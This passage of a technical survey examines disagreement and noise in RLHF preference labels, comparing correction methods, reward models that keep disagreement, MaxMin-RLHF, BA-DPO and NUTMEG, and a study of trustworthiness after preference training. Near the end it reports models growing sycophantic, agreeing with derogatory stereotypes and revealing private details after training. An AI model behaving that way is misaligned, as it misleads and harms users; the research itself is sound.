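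Removing labels usually worked better than reversing them. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that ratings for greetings were among the least stable. Reversing a label cannot repair a pair with a poor prompt, because neither answer is much good. Some of the disputed labels were correct, and reversing those adds errors.

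The winning method had an advantage in this test because reward models both cleaned the data and scored the results. The scoring model was not one of the six, but reward models often favor similar answers. When GPT-4o compared the answers, the method came first only on HelpSteer2, though it stayed near the top elsewhere. Yeh and Li also point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they could not count the correct labels each method removed. A group of reward models that favor similar answers would tend to remove the labels of people who prefer different ones.

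### When a minority looks like an error

The corrected losses and reliability estimates all assume that each pair has one true preference and that any label that disagrees with it is a mistake. Huang and colleagues write that they do not mean to force a single correct answer on every pair, but their calculation still counts a label against the annotator when it differs from the estimated truth.

This assumption fails for the 100 annotators who split 60–40 over the two replies about necklaces. If a developer mistakes the forty dissenting labels for a 40% error rate, the corrected share is $(0.6 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.8) = 1$. The reward model then learns as if everybody preferred the short reply, and the minority vanishes. Smaller misjudgments do less harm:

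| Assumed error rate | Support for the short reply after correction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 100% |

We can't detect the mistake from the labels on this pair, because 60 people who prefer one reply and 40 who prefer the other produce the same split as 100 people who all prefer the first reply but choose the wrong one 40% of the time.

Knowing who gave each label does not solve the problem. Suppose the same 60 annotators always prefer the short reply on pairs of this kind and the other 40 always prefer the long one. RE-PO starts with a reliability of 0.9 for everyone and a model that gives the short reply a 60% chance. A full update raises the majority's reliability to 0.93 and lowers the minority's to 0.86, which makes the model favor the short reply more. Repeating the cycle pushes the majority's reliability toward 1 and the minority's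 toward 0. At that point, training treats the minority's labels as preferences for the short reply.

Real annotators label many kinds of pairs and agree on some of them, so their reliability would rarely fall that far. Cao and colleagues did find a group of annotators on MultiPref whose reliability dropped well below the rest because their labels kept conflicting with the preferences the model was learning. These annotators may have been careless or had different tastes. Huang and colleagues also found a few very low scores on MultiPref, but attributed most of them to annotators who had labelled too few pairs for a good estimate.

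Published error rates make it more likely that differences of opinion will be mistaken for errors. Gao and colleagues state that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy, and Cao and colleagues repeat the range. For human labels, the figure is the rate at which crowd workers disagreed with a reference such as experts' choices. That may be a fair measure of error on questions of fact, but on questions of taste it also includes differences of opinion.

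Asking the same people twice gives a better estimate of the error rate. If annotators have stable views and make random errors on a share $\varepsilon$ of labels, they will contradict themselves on $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of repeated pairs. Contradictions on 18% of repeats would imply an error rate of 10%. That rate would turn the 60–40 split over necklaces into 58–42, and the correction would restore it to 60–40. Repeats do not expose mistakes that annotators make consistently, such as a shared preference for replies with dead web addresses.

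The tests in these studies would not show harm to a minority. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge usually picks a winner even for the pairs of responses that people disagree about most. A method that makes a model follow the majority more firmly could therefore raise its score on these tests while making it worse for everyone else.

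### Resistance to labels and sensitivity to wording

Reward models can still disagree with some of the labels they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a small open reward model on the 160,800 pairs of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. One version was trained only on other datasets, and the other was also trained on these pairs. *SEAL* defines alignment resistance as the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one.

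Resistance fell from 43% before training on the dataset to 26% afterwards. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer was more helpful or harmless, and counted how often it agreed with the annotator.

| Effect of training on the pair | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in line with the label | 48% | 86% |
| Came into line with the label | 26% | 74% |
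| Stayed against the label | 18% | 34% |
| Turned against the label | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo also usually failed to agree with the labels that the reward model resisted. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous pairs in the dataset partly explain this resistance. On this reading, some resistance is desirable. If 26% of labels on a certain kind of pair go against the majority, through error or conviction, a reward model that ranks by majority will contradict those 26%. The two models' agreement does not prove the annotators wrong, though, because the models may have learned similar biases from similar text.

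Revel and colleagues also estimated which features of an answer raise its score. Before training on the dataset, the reward model scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one, but after training it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training therefore taught the reward model much of what developers intended, though its scores still depended partly on style.

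This dependence makes the scores sensitive to wording. When the researchers had the answers rewritten in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to contradict the annotators' choices. Some of those conflicts may be reasonable, because the annotators judged the original wordings and might have chosen differently between the new ones. Mire and colleagues found a related weakness, a loss of accuracy on texts rewritten in African American Language.

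Wrong labels may make this sensitivity worse. In Wu's experiment, scores followed length more closely as corruption grew, which suggests that a reward model relies more on surface features when the labels carry less information about content. Neither Wu nor Revel and colleagues directly tested whether wrong labels increase this sensitivity. A direct test would involve training reward models at several levels of corruption and comparing how they score the same answers before and after rewording.

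## Training methods that keep disagreement

Corrections for label noise assume that each pair of answers has one true preference. Some newer methods drop that assumption and try to preserve disagreement in the trained model. They represent it as the spread of an answer's score, as separate reward models for different groups, or as an estimate of how each annotator tends to choose. Most of them need more information than the list of winners and losers used in ordinary training.

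### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts how an answer's score varies from person to person. In the version that Zhang and colleagues built, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. The score that a random annotator would give the answer follows a bell curve with that mean and spread, and so does the difference between two answers:

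$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people tending to judge similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The corresponding negative ranges count as preferences for B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who give that label, and training moves these predictions toward the real shares. The method therefore needs separate labels from several annotators for each pair, including the strength of each preference.

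Suppose two pairs of answers both have equal means. On one pair the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, and on the other it has a standard deviation of 2:

| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.4 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 79% | 20% |
| Slight preference, either way | 21% | 35% |
| Significant preference, either way | under 1% | 45% |

People are indifferent about the first pair and divided over the second. A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a score gap of zero.

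To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculated $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 other examples. A low value means the spread is large compared with the gap. For HelpSteer2, they also tried a second design that predicts the share of annotators who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. An answer counts as divisive if the design predicts many ones and many fives for it.

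| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, trained only on who won | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, trained on all label types | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

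The full mean-and-spread model was as accurate as the standard model and, unlike the standard model, spotted contested pairs better than chance (0.5). The improvement on MultiPref is too large to be luck, but at 0.615 the model is still a weak detector. If the scores of contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 20% of uncontested pairs would catch about a third of contested ones. Out of 1,000 MultiPref pairs, it would catch roughly 37 of the 110 contested pairs and wrongly flag 178 others.

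The version trained only on which answer won is an earlier design by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Its poor accuracy may be due to its loss, which depends only on the ratio of the gap between the mean scores to their spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels can't determine the size of either. Labels such as "slightly better" help because they tie the scores to a scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding coarse labels for the quality of each answer.

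Even when the spread $\sigma$ is fitted well, a large value could come from people with firm but opposite views or from people who would each answer differently if asked again. Distinguishing the two requires the same people to label the same items more than once.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove contested pairs or handle them separately during RLHF, but they leave training a policy to future work. A developer could also subtract a multiple of $\sigma$ from $\mu$, which would steer the policy away from answers that some people strongly dislike. That would favor bland answers, even when a user would have preferred a bold one.

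#### Margins scaled by predicted disagreement

A cheaper approach keeps a single score per answer and changes how hard each label pushes on it. Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama-3 70B, an open language model, judge every training pair ten times, with some randomness in its replies. If $k$ of the $n$ judgments favor one answer, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 10–0 result gives a margin $m$ of 1, an 8–2 result 0.6 and a 5–5 result 0. The reward model is then trained to minimize $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$, where $y_w$ is still the answer preferred in the human label.

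When the two scores are equal, training pushes them apart with a weight of 0.5 if the label's margin is 0, as in ordinary training, and 0.73 if the margin is 1. With a margin of 1, the weight falls to 0.5 only once the gap between the scores reaches 1, so the scores of pairs with a clear winner end up further apart. Contested pairs still get the ordinary push toward the one human annotator's choice, so the method distinguishes them from clear pairs but does not bring their two scores closer together.

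Three people estimated how ten users would split on each of 150 pairs. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 where several answers were acceptable and stayed at 0.80 where only one was correct. The largest gain was on PRISM (0.47 to 0.66), but the correlation fell on two of the six datasets, and each dataset contributed only 25 pairs. Ten replies from one language model are a poor substitute for ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can imitate human variety. They also did not train a policy.

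### Protecting the worst-served group

A spread shows that people disagree but not who is on which side. If developers know which annotators belong together, they can train a reward model for each group and ask the policy to satisfy them all. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the policy whose worst-served group does best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\big]$$

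Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. Training alternates between calculating the policy's average score under each group's reward model and making a PPO update that raises the lowest average.

#### What the majority gives up

In the necklace example, 60 people prefer the short reply and 40 prefer the long one. We assume that each person gets a benefit of 1 from the reply they prefer and 0 from the other, and we ignore the drift penalty.

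| Policy | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Short 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Short 50% of the time (MaxMin) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The majority loses half its benefit, and the average falls by 0.10. Group size does not appear in the objective, so MaxMin would choose the same policy with 99 people on one side and one on the other. The average would then fall from 0.99 to 0.50, a large loss to accommodate one person's taste in gift advice. If a medium-length reply gives everybody 0.8, MaxMin picks that reply, but with the original split, so would a policy that maximizes the average.

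The objective also compares scores across groups, which preference labels do not justify. Suppose the minority's reward model gives every reply one extra point. It fits the minority's labels exactly as well as before, but the minority's average is now at least 1 whatever the policy does. The majority becomes the worst-served group, so this arbitrary constant reverses the outcome and the MaxMin policy writes only the short reply.

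MinMax-DPO minimizes the largest regret of any group, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). A group's regret is the difference between the benefit it could have had and the benefit it gets, so adding a point to all of one group's scores doesn't change its regret. Multiplying one group's scores by ten would still distort the comparison between groups.

#### Finding the groups

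Chakraborty and colleagues need to know which labels came from the same person, but not the annotators' backgrounds. They choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They then assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's labels together, retrain each model on the labels from its assigned annotators, and repeat these two steps.

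One label is weak evidence of which group an annotator belongs to. If one reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5, the first fits only 1.4 times as well. After ten such labels, it fits $1.4^{10}$, or about 29, times as well. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated all the users, following instructions about what to prefer, and real annotators are less consistent.

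In another test, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tried their own version of EM-DPO, a related method, on 60 simulated annotators in three equal classes. It failed to separate the classes, putting 54 to 58 of the annotators in a single one.

If there is no record of who gave each label, it may be impossible to identify groups with different preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparing only two answers at a time can make different groups' preferences impossible to separate, and that comparing three could help.

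Developers can also sort individual labels by the reasons behind them. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels by the similarity of annotators' written justifications, by a fixed list of human values, or by demographics. Their preference model divides the gap between two responses' scores by a number learned for each group, then applies the logistic function. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference in a group whose number is 1 and a 58% preference in one whose number is 3. Wu's choice-blindness experiment is a reason to be careful about grouping labels by written justifications, since people readily justify choices they did not make.

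#### Results in trained models

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed how a single reward model fails a small group. When the two groups were equal in size, its accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a similar pattern in DPO, where reward margins on the minority's preferences were negative and became more negative during training.

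They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, once from each group's point of view. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
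| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin improved the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the lopsided training in the last row, without lowering the first group's. But the MaxMin models apparently learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained 2 to 8 points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 50 prompts. Recruiting more annotators from the small group may provide much of the benefit.

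The majority also lost nothing, which is surprising given the arithmetic in the necklace example. The reason is clear in a smaller experiment with GPT-2, where four fifths of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones. A review can be both, and MaxMin produced reviews that were. These experiments show that the method can find a compromise, but they are poor evidence of how much the majority would lose when the groups want opposite things.

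*MPO* (2025) adds two practical complaints about MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing competing goals makes training unstable, and several reward models plus reinforcement learning make it expensive.

### Estimating each annotator's bias

Sometimes annotators share a preference that a developer does not want the model to learn. A worst-group objective cannot remove this preference, because every group has it. BA-DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues published in September 2026, models the unwanted preference directly.

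The developer first declares an attribute, such as length or a woman's name in the signature, and writes a rule that sets $\delta(y)$ to 1 for answers with the attribute and 0 for the rest. The method assumes that annotator $k$ chooses as if such answers scored $b_k$ points more than they deserve. The DPO loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l) + b_k\,[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

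where $g_\theta$ is each answer's gain under the policy, as in ordinary DPO. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together. If both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the extra term is zero.

Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1, in log-odds, toward long answers. She compares 100 pairs of equally good answers and picks the long one 73 times. At the start of ordinary DPO, every label has a weight of 0.5, so training on her labels makes long answers more likely relative to short ones. If the loss includes her bias, a label for the long answer has a weight of 0.27 and a label for the short one has a weight of 0.73. Since $73 \times 0.27$ and $27 \times 0.73$ both equal 19.7, her labels no longer push the policy toward either length.

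#### Why someone has to declare the bias

An unbiased annotator would make the same 73 choices if long answers really were one point better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the predicted choices stay the same whenever every annotator's bias goes up by some amount and the true score of answers with the attribute goes down by the same amount. The labels can therefore show that one annotator favors long answers more than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is bias.

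The developer therefore has to decide which attributes count as bias. Any bias left undeclared stays in the policy. Few people would defend a preference for answers signed by a woman, but a longer answer is sometimes more useful. If the developer declared refusals to be the attribute, the method would discount the annotators' shared preference for refusing dangerous requests. The developer also has to decide how often the finished model should show the attribute. By default it keeps roughly the rate of the starting model, including any bias already there, but the developer can set a different target.

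Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For the first, they added signatures to existing answers and simulated 60 annotators who favored names typical of women and of Black Americans. The second was MultiPref, which has 227 real annotators, and the attribute was answer length. The first four rows show how likely the model was to sign with such a name, and the last two show the average length of its answers in tokens.

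| Model and attribute | Before | DPO | BA-DPO, one shared bias | BA-DPO, individual biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, woman's name | 50% | 96% | 55% | 54% |
| Qwen 0.5B, Black-coded name | 52% | 99% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 8B, woman's name | 47% | 97% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 8B, Black-coded name | 52% | 99% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen 0.5B, length | 289 | 385 | 341 | 335 |
| Llama 8B, length | 310 | 378 | 344 | 347 |

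The test on names favors BA-DPO, because the simulated annotators chose by the same formula that BA-DPO assumes. The results on length are more realistic but weaker, and BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. A reward model used as a judge gave the small model's answers about the same scores under BA-DPO as under DPO. It scored the larger model's answers somewhat lower under BA-DPO (6.1 against 6.5), but it also tended to score longer answers higher, so the drop may not reflect worse answers.

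#### The privacy cost

Using a separate bias estimate for each of 60 or 227 annotators, instead of one shared estimate, made almost no difference to the finished model. A policy never receives the annotator's identity, so it can't reproduce differences between annotators, and the correction needs only their average bias.

The individual estimates were accurate, though, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true biases in the simulation. For real people, the estimates would record how much each worker favors or disfavors women's or Black Americans' names, and an employer could use them to dismiss someone. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that the estimates could flag biased annotators during labelling, and they also recommend treating annotator identifiers and bias estimates as personal data.

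Estimates of a person's bias can be badly wrong when that person gave few labels. If someone picked the longer answer in all three relevant pairs she saw, her best-fitting bias would be infinite. Developers who only want to correct a shared bias can avoid this problem by estimating a single number for everyone, which doesn't require knowing who gave each label.

It is harder to adapt a model to different people without knowing who gave each label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that an earlier method for learning personal reward functions needs annotator identifiers during training, and explores ways to learn from anonymous labels instead.

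### Separating error from disagreement

BA-DPO relies on someone to specify which tendencies count as bias. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to separate careless labels from real differences between groups. It assumes that each item has one true label per group, and that an annotator either reports her own group's true label or, with some probability, ignores the item and labels it by habit. It estimates each annotator's reliability and each group's true labels together, using the annotators' labels and group memberships.

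Suppose three annotators from one group call a comment offensive and two from another group call it inoffensive. A majority vote returns "offensive". NUTMEG considers the second group separately. If its two annotators are each attentive 90% of the time and otherwise pick a label at random, each gives the group's true label with probability 0.95 and the wrong one with probability 0.05. The evidence that the group's true label is "inoffensive" is then $(0.95/0.05)^2$, or 361 to 1. With a single annotator who is attentive half the time, it would be only 3 to 1.

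In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability. MACE, an older method that assumes one true label for everybody, averaged 0.58. A developer using MACE might therefore exclude careful annotators because they belong to the minority.

Recovering a small group's views takes many labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy, but at 10%, even 15 were too few. With five random annotators per item, about 59% of items would have no label from a 10% minority. Choosing annotators so that every group labels every item would be much cheaper than collecting more labels at random.

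On real politeness ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's ratings better than those trained on MACE's labels or majority votes. They had no clear advantage on offensiveness, where Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions varied more within groups than between them.

NUTMEG's main assumption fails if members of the same group sincerely disagree with one another. The method treats a woman who disagrees with most other women in the dataset as careless, just as older methods treat a minority group as careless. In Ali and colleagues' data, women often disagreed with one another about toxicity, as did men, so many sincere labels would contradict those of the annotator's own group.

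### Which methods have changed a finished model

| Method | Data beyond ordinary labels | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-spread reward model | Several labels per pair, with strength | Reward model only |
| Disagreement-scaled margin | Ten judgments per pair from a language model | Reward model only |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotator identities, many labels each | Finished model, simulated users |
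| BA-DPO | A declared attribute, identities optional | Finished model, simulated and real annotators |
| NUTMEG | Annotators' groups, several labels per item | Classifiers only |

BA-DPO has the best evidence for changing a finished model in the intended direction, although it removes a shared preference rather than preserving a minority's. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over training on balanced data is uncertain. Ali and colleagues' models also became less toxic when every rating was kept, but the extra data may explain that. For spreads and margins, the improvement in the policy is only inferred from the improvement in the reward model. Neither method requires a policy to vary its answers to a contested prompt, so it could still settle on one answer to each.

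The studies of MaxMin-RLHF and BA-DPO used language models and reward models as judges. They did not test whether people whose preferences had been overridden liked the new model better.

### Which disagreements deserve keeping

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should preserve human variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves a model's accuracy. Their best reason is that language models now affect people's decisions and political beliefs, and preference data is a point where human judgment explicitly enters the models' training. Reducing that judgment to one label per pair creates a false consensus. When a single decision is unavoidable, they would record the dissent, as courts do when judges disagree. They recommend publishing every annotator's labels and choosing annotators who reflect the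 people the model will serve.

They exclude misread instructions and wrong clicks from the variation worth keeping, and concede that such errors are hard to tell from real variation in practice. A deeper weakness is that some sincere variation is prejudice. An annotator who consistently marks down answers signed with Black-coded names is not making a mistake by their definition. If variation has value in itself, they need a further principle to explain why a developer may remove her ratings.

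Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the treatment of disagreement should depend on what annotators are there to do. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne matches these roles to different questions:

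| Question | Annotators' role | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Mostly error, so a majority vote can work |
| Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a song? | Evidence about community views | Record the shares on each side |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgment | Noise |
| Should the model say who won a disputed election? | Authority | Needs a voting rule that people accept as fair |

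This view is useful because it exposes contradictory designs. A company can't claim that its annotators speak for the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. It also can't claim public authority for a dataset like Anthropic's, in which about 20 people supplied most of the labels. Coyne recommends separate labelling procedures for separate qualities.

The scheme has to assign each question to a role, and people often disagree about the assignment. Coyne accepts that the election question has a factual answer, yet the scheme assigns the decision to public authority because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Coyne also leaves open how to weigh qualities against each other when separate procedures give conflicting results.

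The two positions conflict most directly over style, the largest source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data. Coyne holds that a company may choose the tone of its own product and treat dissenting annotators as noise. Xu, Santosh and Plank consider differences over tone and conciseness to be human variation worth preserving. Coyne has the better case when users can easily ask for another tone, because the company's default is then only a small inconvenience.

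Others would use agreed standards to settle questions of fact and serious harm. Padmakumar and colleagues cite critics of preference training who want written principles, or norms that people with different interests set through deliberation. The best argument for this is that a model that reproduced annotators' mistakes about a medicine would sometimes recommend a dangerous dose to a user. A worst-group objective could be worse, because a small group that wanted instructions for a weapon would influence the policy as much as everyone else combined.

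Standards for "serious harm" are weakest where people disagree about what counts as serious. One of the safety disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref was over whether there are acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The people who write a standard for such cases may be less representative than the annotators they overrule. Standards are most convincing for questions about doses and weapons, where agreement is easy to get. For disciplining pets, a standard would only move the disagreement from the annotators to the committee that writes it.

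## Bias, truthfulness, toxicity and privacy after preference training

General-purpose preference labels record which reply people liked better overall, so people can prefer a reply that contains a false claim or a stereotype. A model trained on such labels could become more pleasant without becoming more trustworthy. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li et al., 2024) tested this on four small models that are now several generations old.

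The researchers started from Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, none of which had been trained as an assistant. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the preferred replies in about 100,000 comparisons from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They then trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO. They ran the same tests before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO or DPO to see at which stage each change appeared.

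### Five tests

To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues had the models continue about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to draw out offensive text. Each model wrote five continuations per sentence, and Perspective API, a widely used automatic detector, scored them from 0 to 1. They kept only the highest of the five scores for each sentence, so the average across sentences reflects a model's worst behavior more than its typical behavior.

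To measure stereotypical bias, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 derogatory statements about 24 social groups, and counted the "yes" answers. To test ethics, they described 983 wrong acts, such as copying from another student's exam, and asked whether each was morally wrong. They counted the "no" answers, in which a model failed to recognize a wrong act.

The truthfulness test used multiple-choice questions with four or five options each from the TruthfulQA benchmark. In the privacy test, each of 1,800 prompts contained personal details such as phone numbers, a statement that they were private, and then a request for one of them.

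| Measure | Average change | Where most of the change appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the worst continuation | Close to zero | Slight rise in fine-tuning, slight fall in PPO or DPO |
| Agreement with stereotypes | +150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Wrong acts not recognized | −31% | Fine-tuning, then a further fall in PPO or DPO |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | −25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
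| Private details revealed | +12% | PPO or DPO |

These are relative changes. The models failed to recognize 56.8% of the wrong acts before preference training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, so the 31% improvement is a drop of about 17 percentage points. Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% of statements to over 80%.

The privacy test measures only whether a model obeys an instruction to keep something private when a later request conflicts with it. The private details are in the same prompt as the request, so a model that repeats a phone number gives it to someone who already has it. Li and colleagues think the helpfulness labels taught the models to comply with the most recent request, which would explain why the rise came from PPO and DPO.

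Some of the fall in truthfulness may come from models failing to follow the answer format. A model had to repeat one of the listed options, so one that had learned to chat might answer correctly in its own words and get no credit. Li and colleagues give the rate of correctly formatted answers only for the untrained models (92% to 100%). In their example, the model gave the number of the correct option followed by the opposite claim.

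### Saying yes more often

The prompts in the ethics and bias tests both ended with "Between Yes and No, I choose". "Yes" was always the correct answer in the ethics test and always the biased answer in the bias test, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score for ethics and the worst possible score for bias. An increase in how often the models answered "yes" could therefore have produced both the study's best result, on ethics, and its worst, on bias.

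Simple yes-saying probably doesn't explain everything, because the two scores moved by different amounts. The share of wrong acts that the models called wrong or were unsure about rose by about 17 points, while agreement with stereotypes rose by more than 40. Li and colleagues suggest that training on the labels made the models sycophantic, which would affect a question about agreement more than a question about morals. They could have tested for yes-saying by adding harmless acts to the morals test and statements that contradict stereotypes to the stereotype test, but they used neither.

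The scoring may also have exaggerated the size of the change. On both tests, the researchers recorded one answer per question at settings that nearly always return the model's most likely answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 45% on every statement would almost always answer "no". If training raised that probability to 55%, the model would almost always answer "yes", and its bias score would jump from about 0 to about 1. A real model's probabilities vary from statement to statement, so the jump would be smaller, but the score can still double after a modest change in probabilities.

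Training also made the models' output less varied. Llama-7B's perplexity on its own continuations, roughly the number of likely next words at each step, fell from 6.4 before training to 6.1 after fine-tuning and 5.7 after PPO. Li and colleagues see this as a second cause of the decline, since a model that has learned an undesirable behavior will show it more often if its output varies less.

### Tracing a change to single examples

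Li and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples had caused each change. Retraining a model without each example in turn would answer the question directly but cost far too much. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of an example from the finished model:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test question with the model's answers to it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the change in the loss as each of the model's parameters $\theta$ increases, and the Hessian $H$ describes how quickly the gradients change. The result estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if $z$ counted slightly more in training.

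For example, in a model with a single parameter, if the gradient is −1 for the training example and −2 for the test answer, and $H$ is 4, the influence is $-(-2)\times\frac{1}{4}\times(-1) = -0.5$. Training on either one would increase the parameter, so giving the training example more weight makes the test answer more likely. Li and colleagues reversed the sign, so that a positive score means an example contributed to the observed change. They then divided by the largest score in the dataset to put every contribution between −1 and 1.

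Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a language model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf. DataInf suits models in which training made only a simple change to each layer, so they replaced the actual changes with simplified versions. For PPO, they calculated influence on the reward model, because the language model never trains on the comparisons directly.

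At best, a high score means that giving the example slightly more weight would have pushed the model further in the direction it went. It doesn't show that the annotator chose wrongly, since a sensible choice between two bad replies can still reinforce bad behavior. To check the method, Li and colleagues picked examples that looked harmful to them and found that most of the scores matched their expectations. They suggest that developers could use the scores to prune a dataset, but they did not retrain a model without the high-scoring examples. A convincing test would compare a model retrained that way with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

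Averages of these scores are harder to interpret than single scores because each score is divided by the largest one, so one extreme example shrinks the scores of all the others. The average contribution of fine-tuning to Pythia-6.9B's loss of truthfulness was only 0.021, which Li and colleagues say usually means that a few examples drove most of the change.

### Were the labels to blame?

Li and colleagues conclude that generic human preferences are misaligned with trustworthiness. But every model in the study learned from the same preference labels, so the experiment can't show whether the results would have differed if annotators had been more careful or had chosen at random.

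Comparing the training stages gives some indirect evidence about the labels' role. Most of the rise in bias and fall in truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates the preferred replies and never sees the rejected ones. Labels affect this stage only by determining which of two replies the model copies. If both replies came from similar models and had similar faults, copying either could have had much the same effect.

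The researchers compared the preferred and rejected replies only for toxicity. Perspective API rated 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as more likely toxic than not. If the preferred replies had been chosen at random, about 7.2% would have been toxic, so the annotators' choices removed about a fifth of the toxic replies a model would learn to imitate. The annotators could not avoid a toxic reply when both replies in a pair were toxic. Chehbouni and colleagues judged many of the preferred replies in the harmlessness part to be harmful, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) mentions a few swear words even in the helpfulness part.

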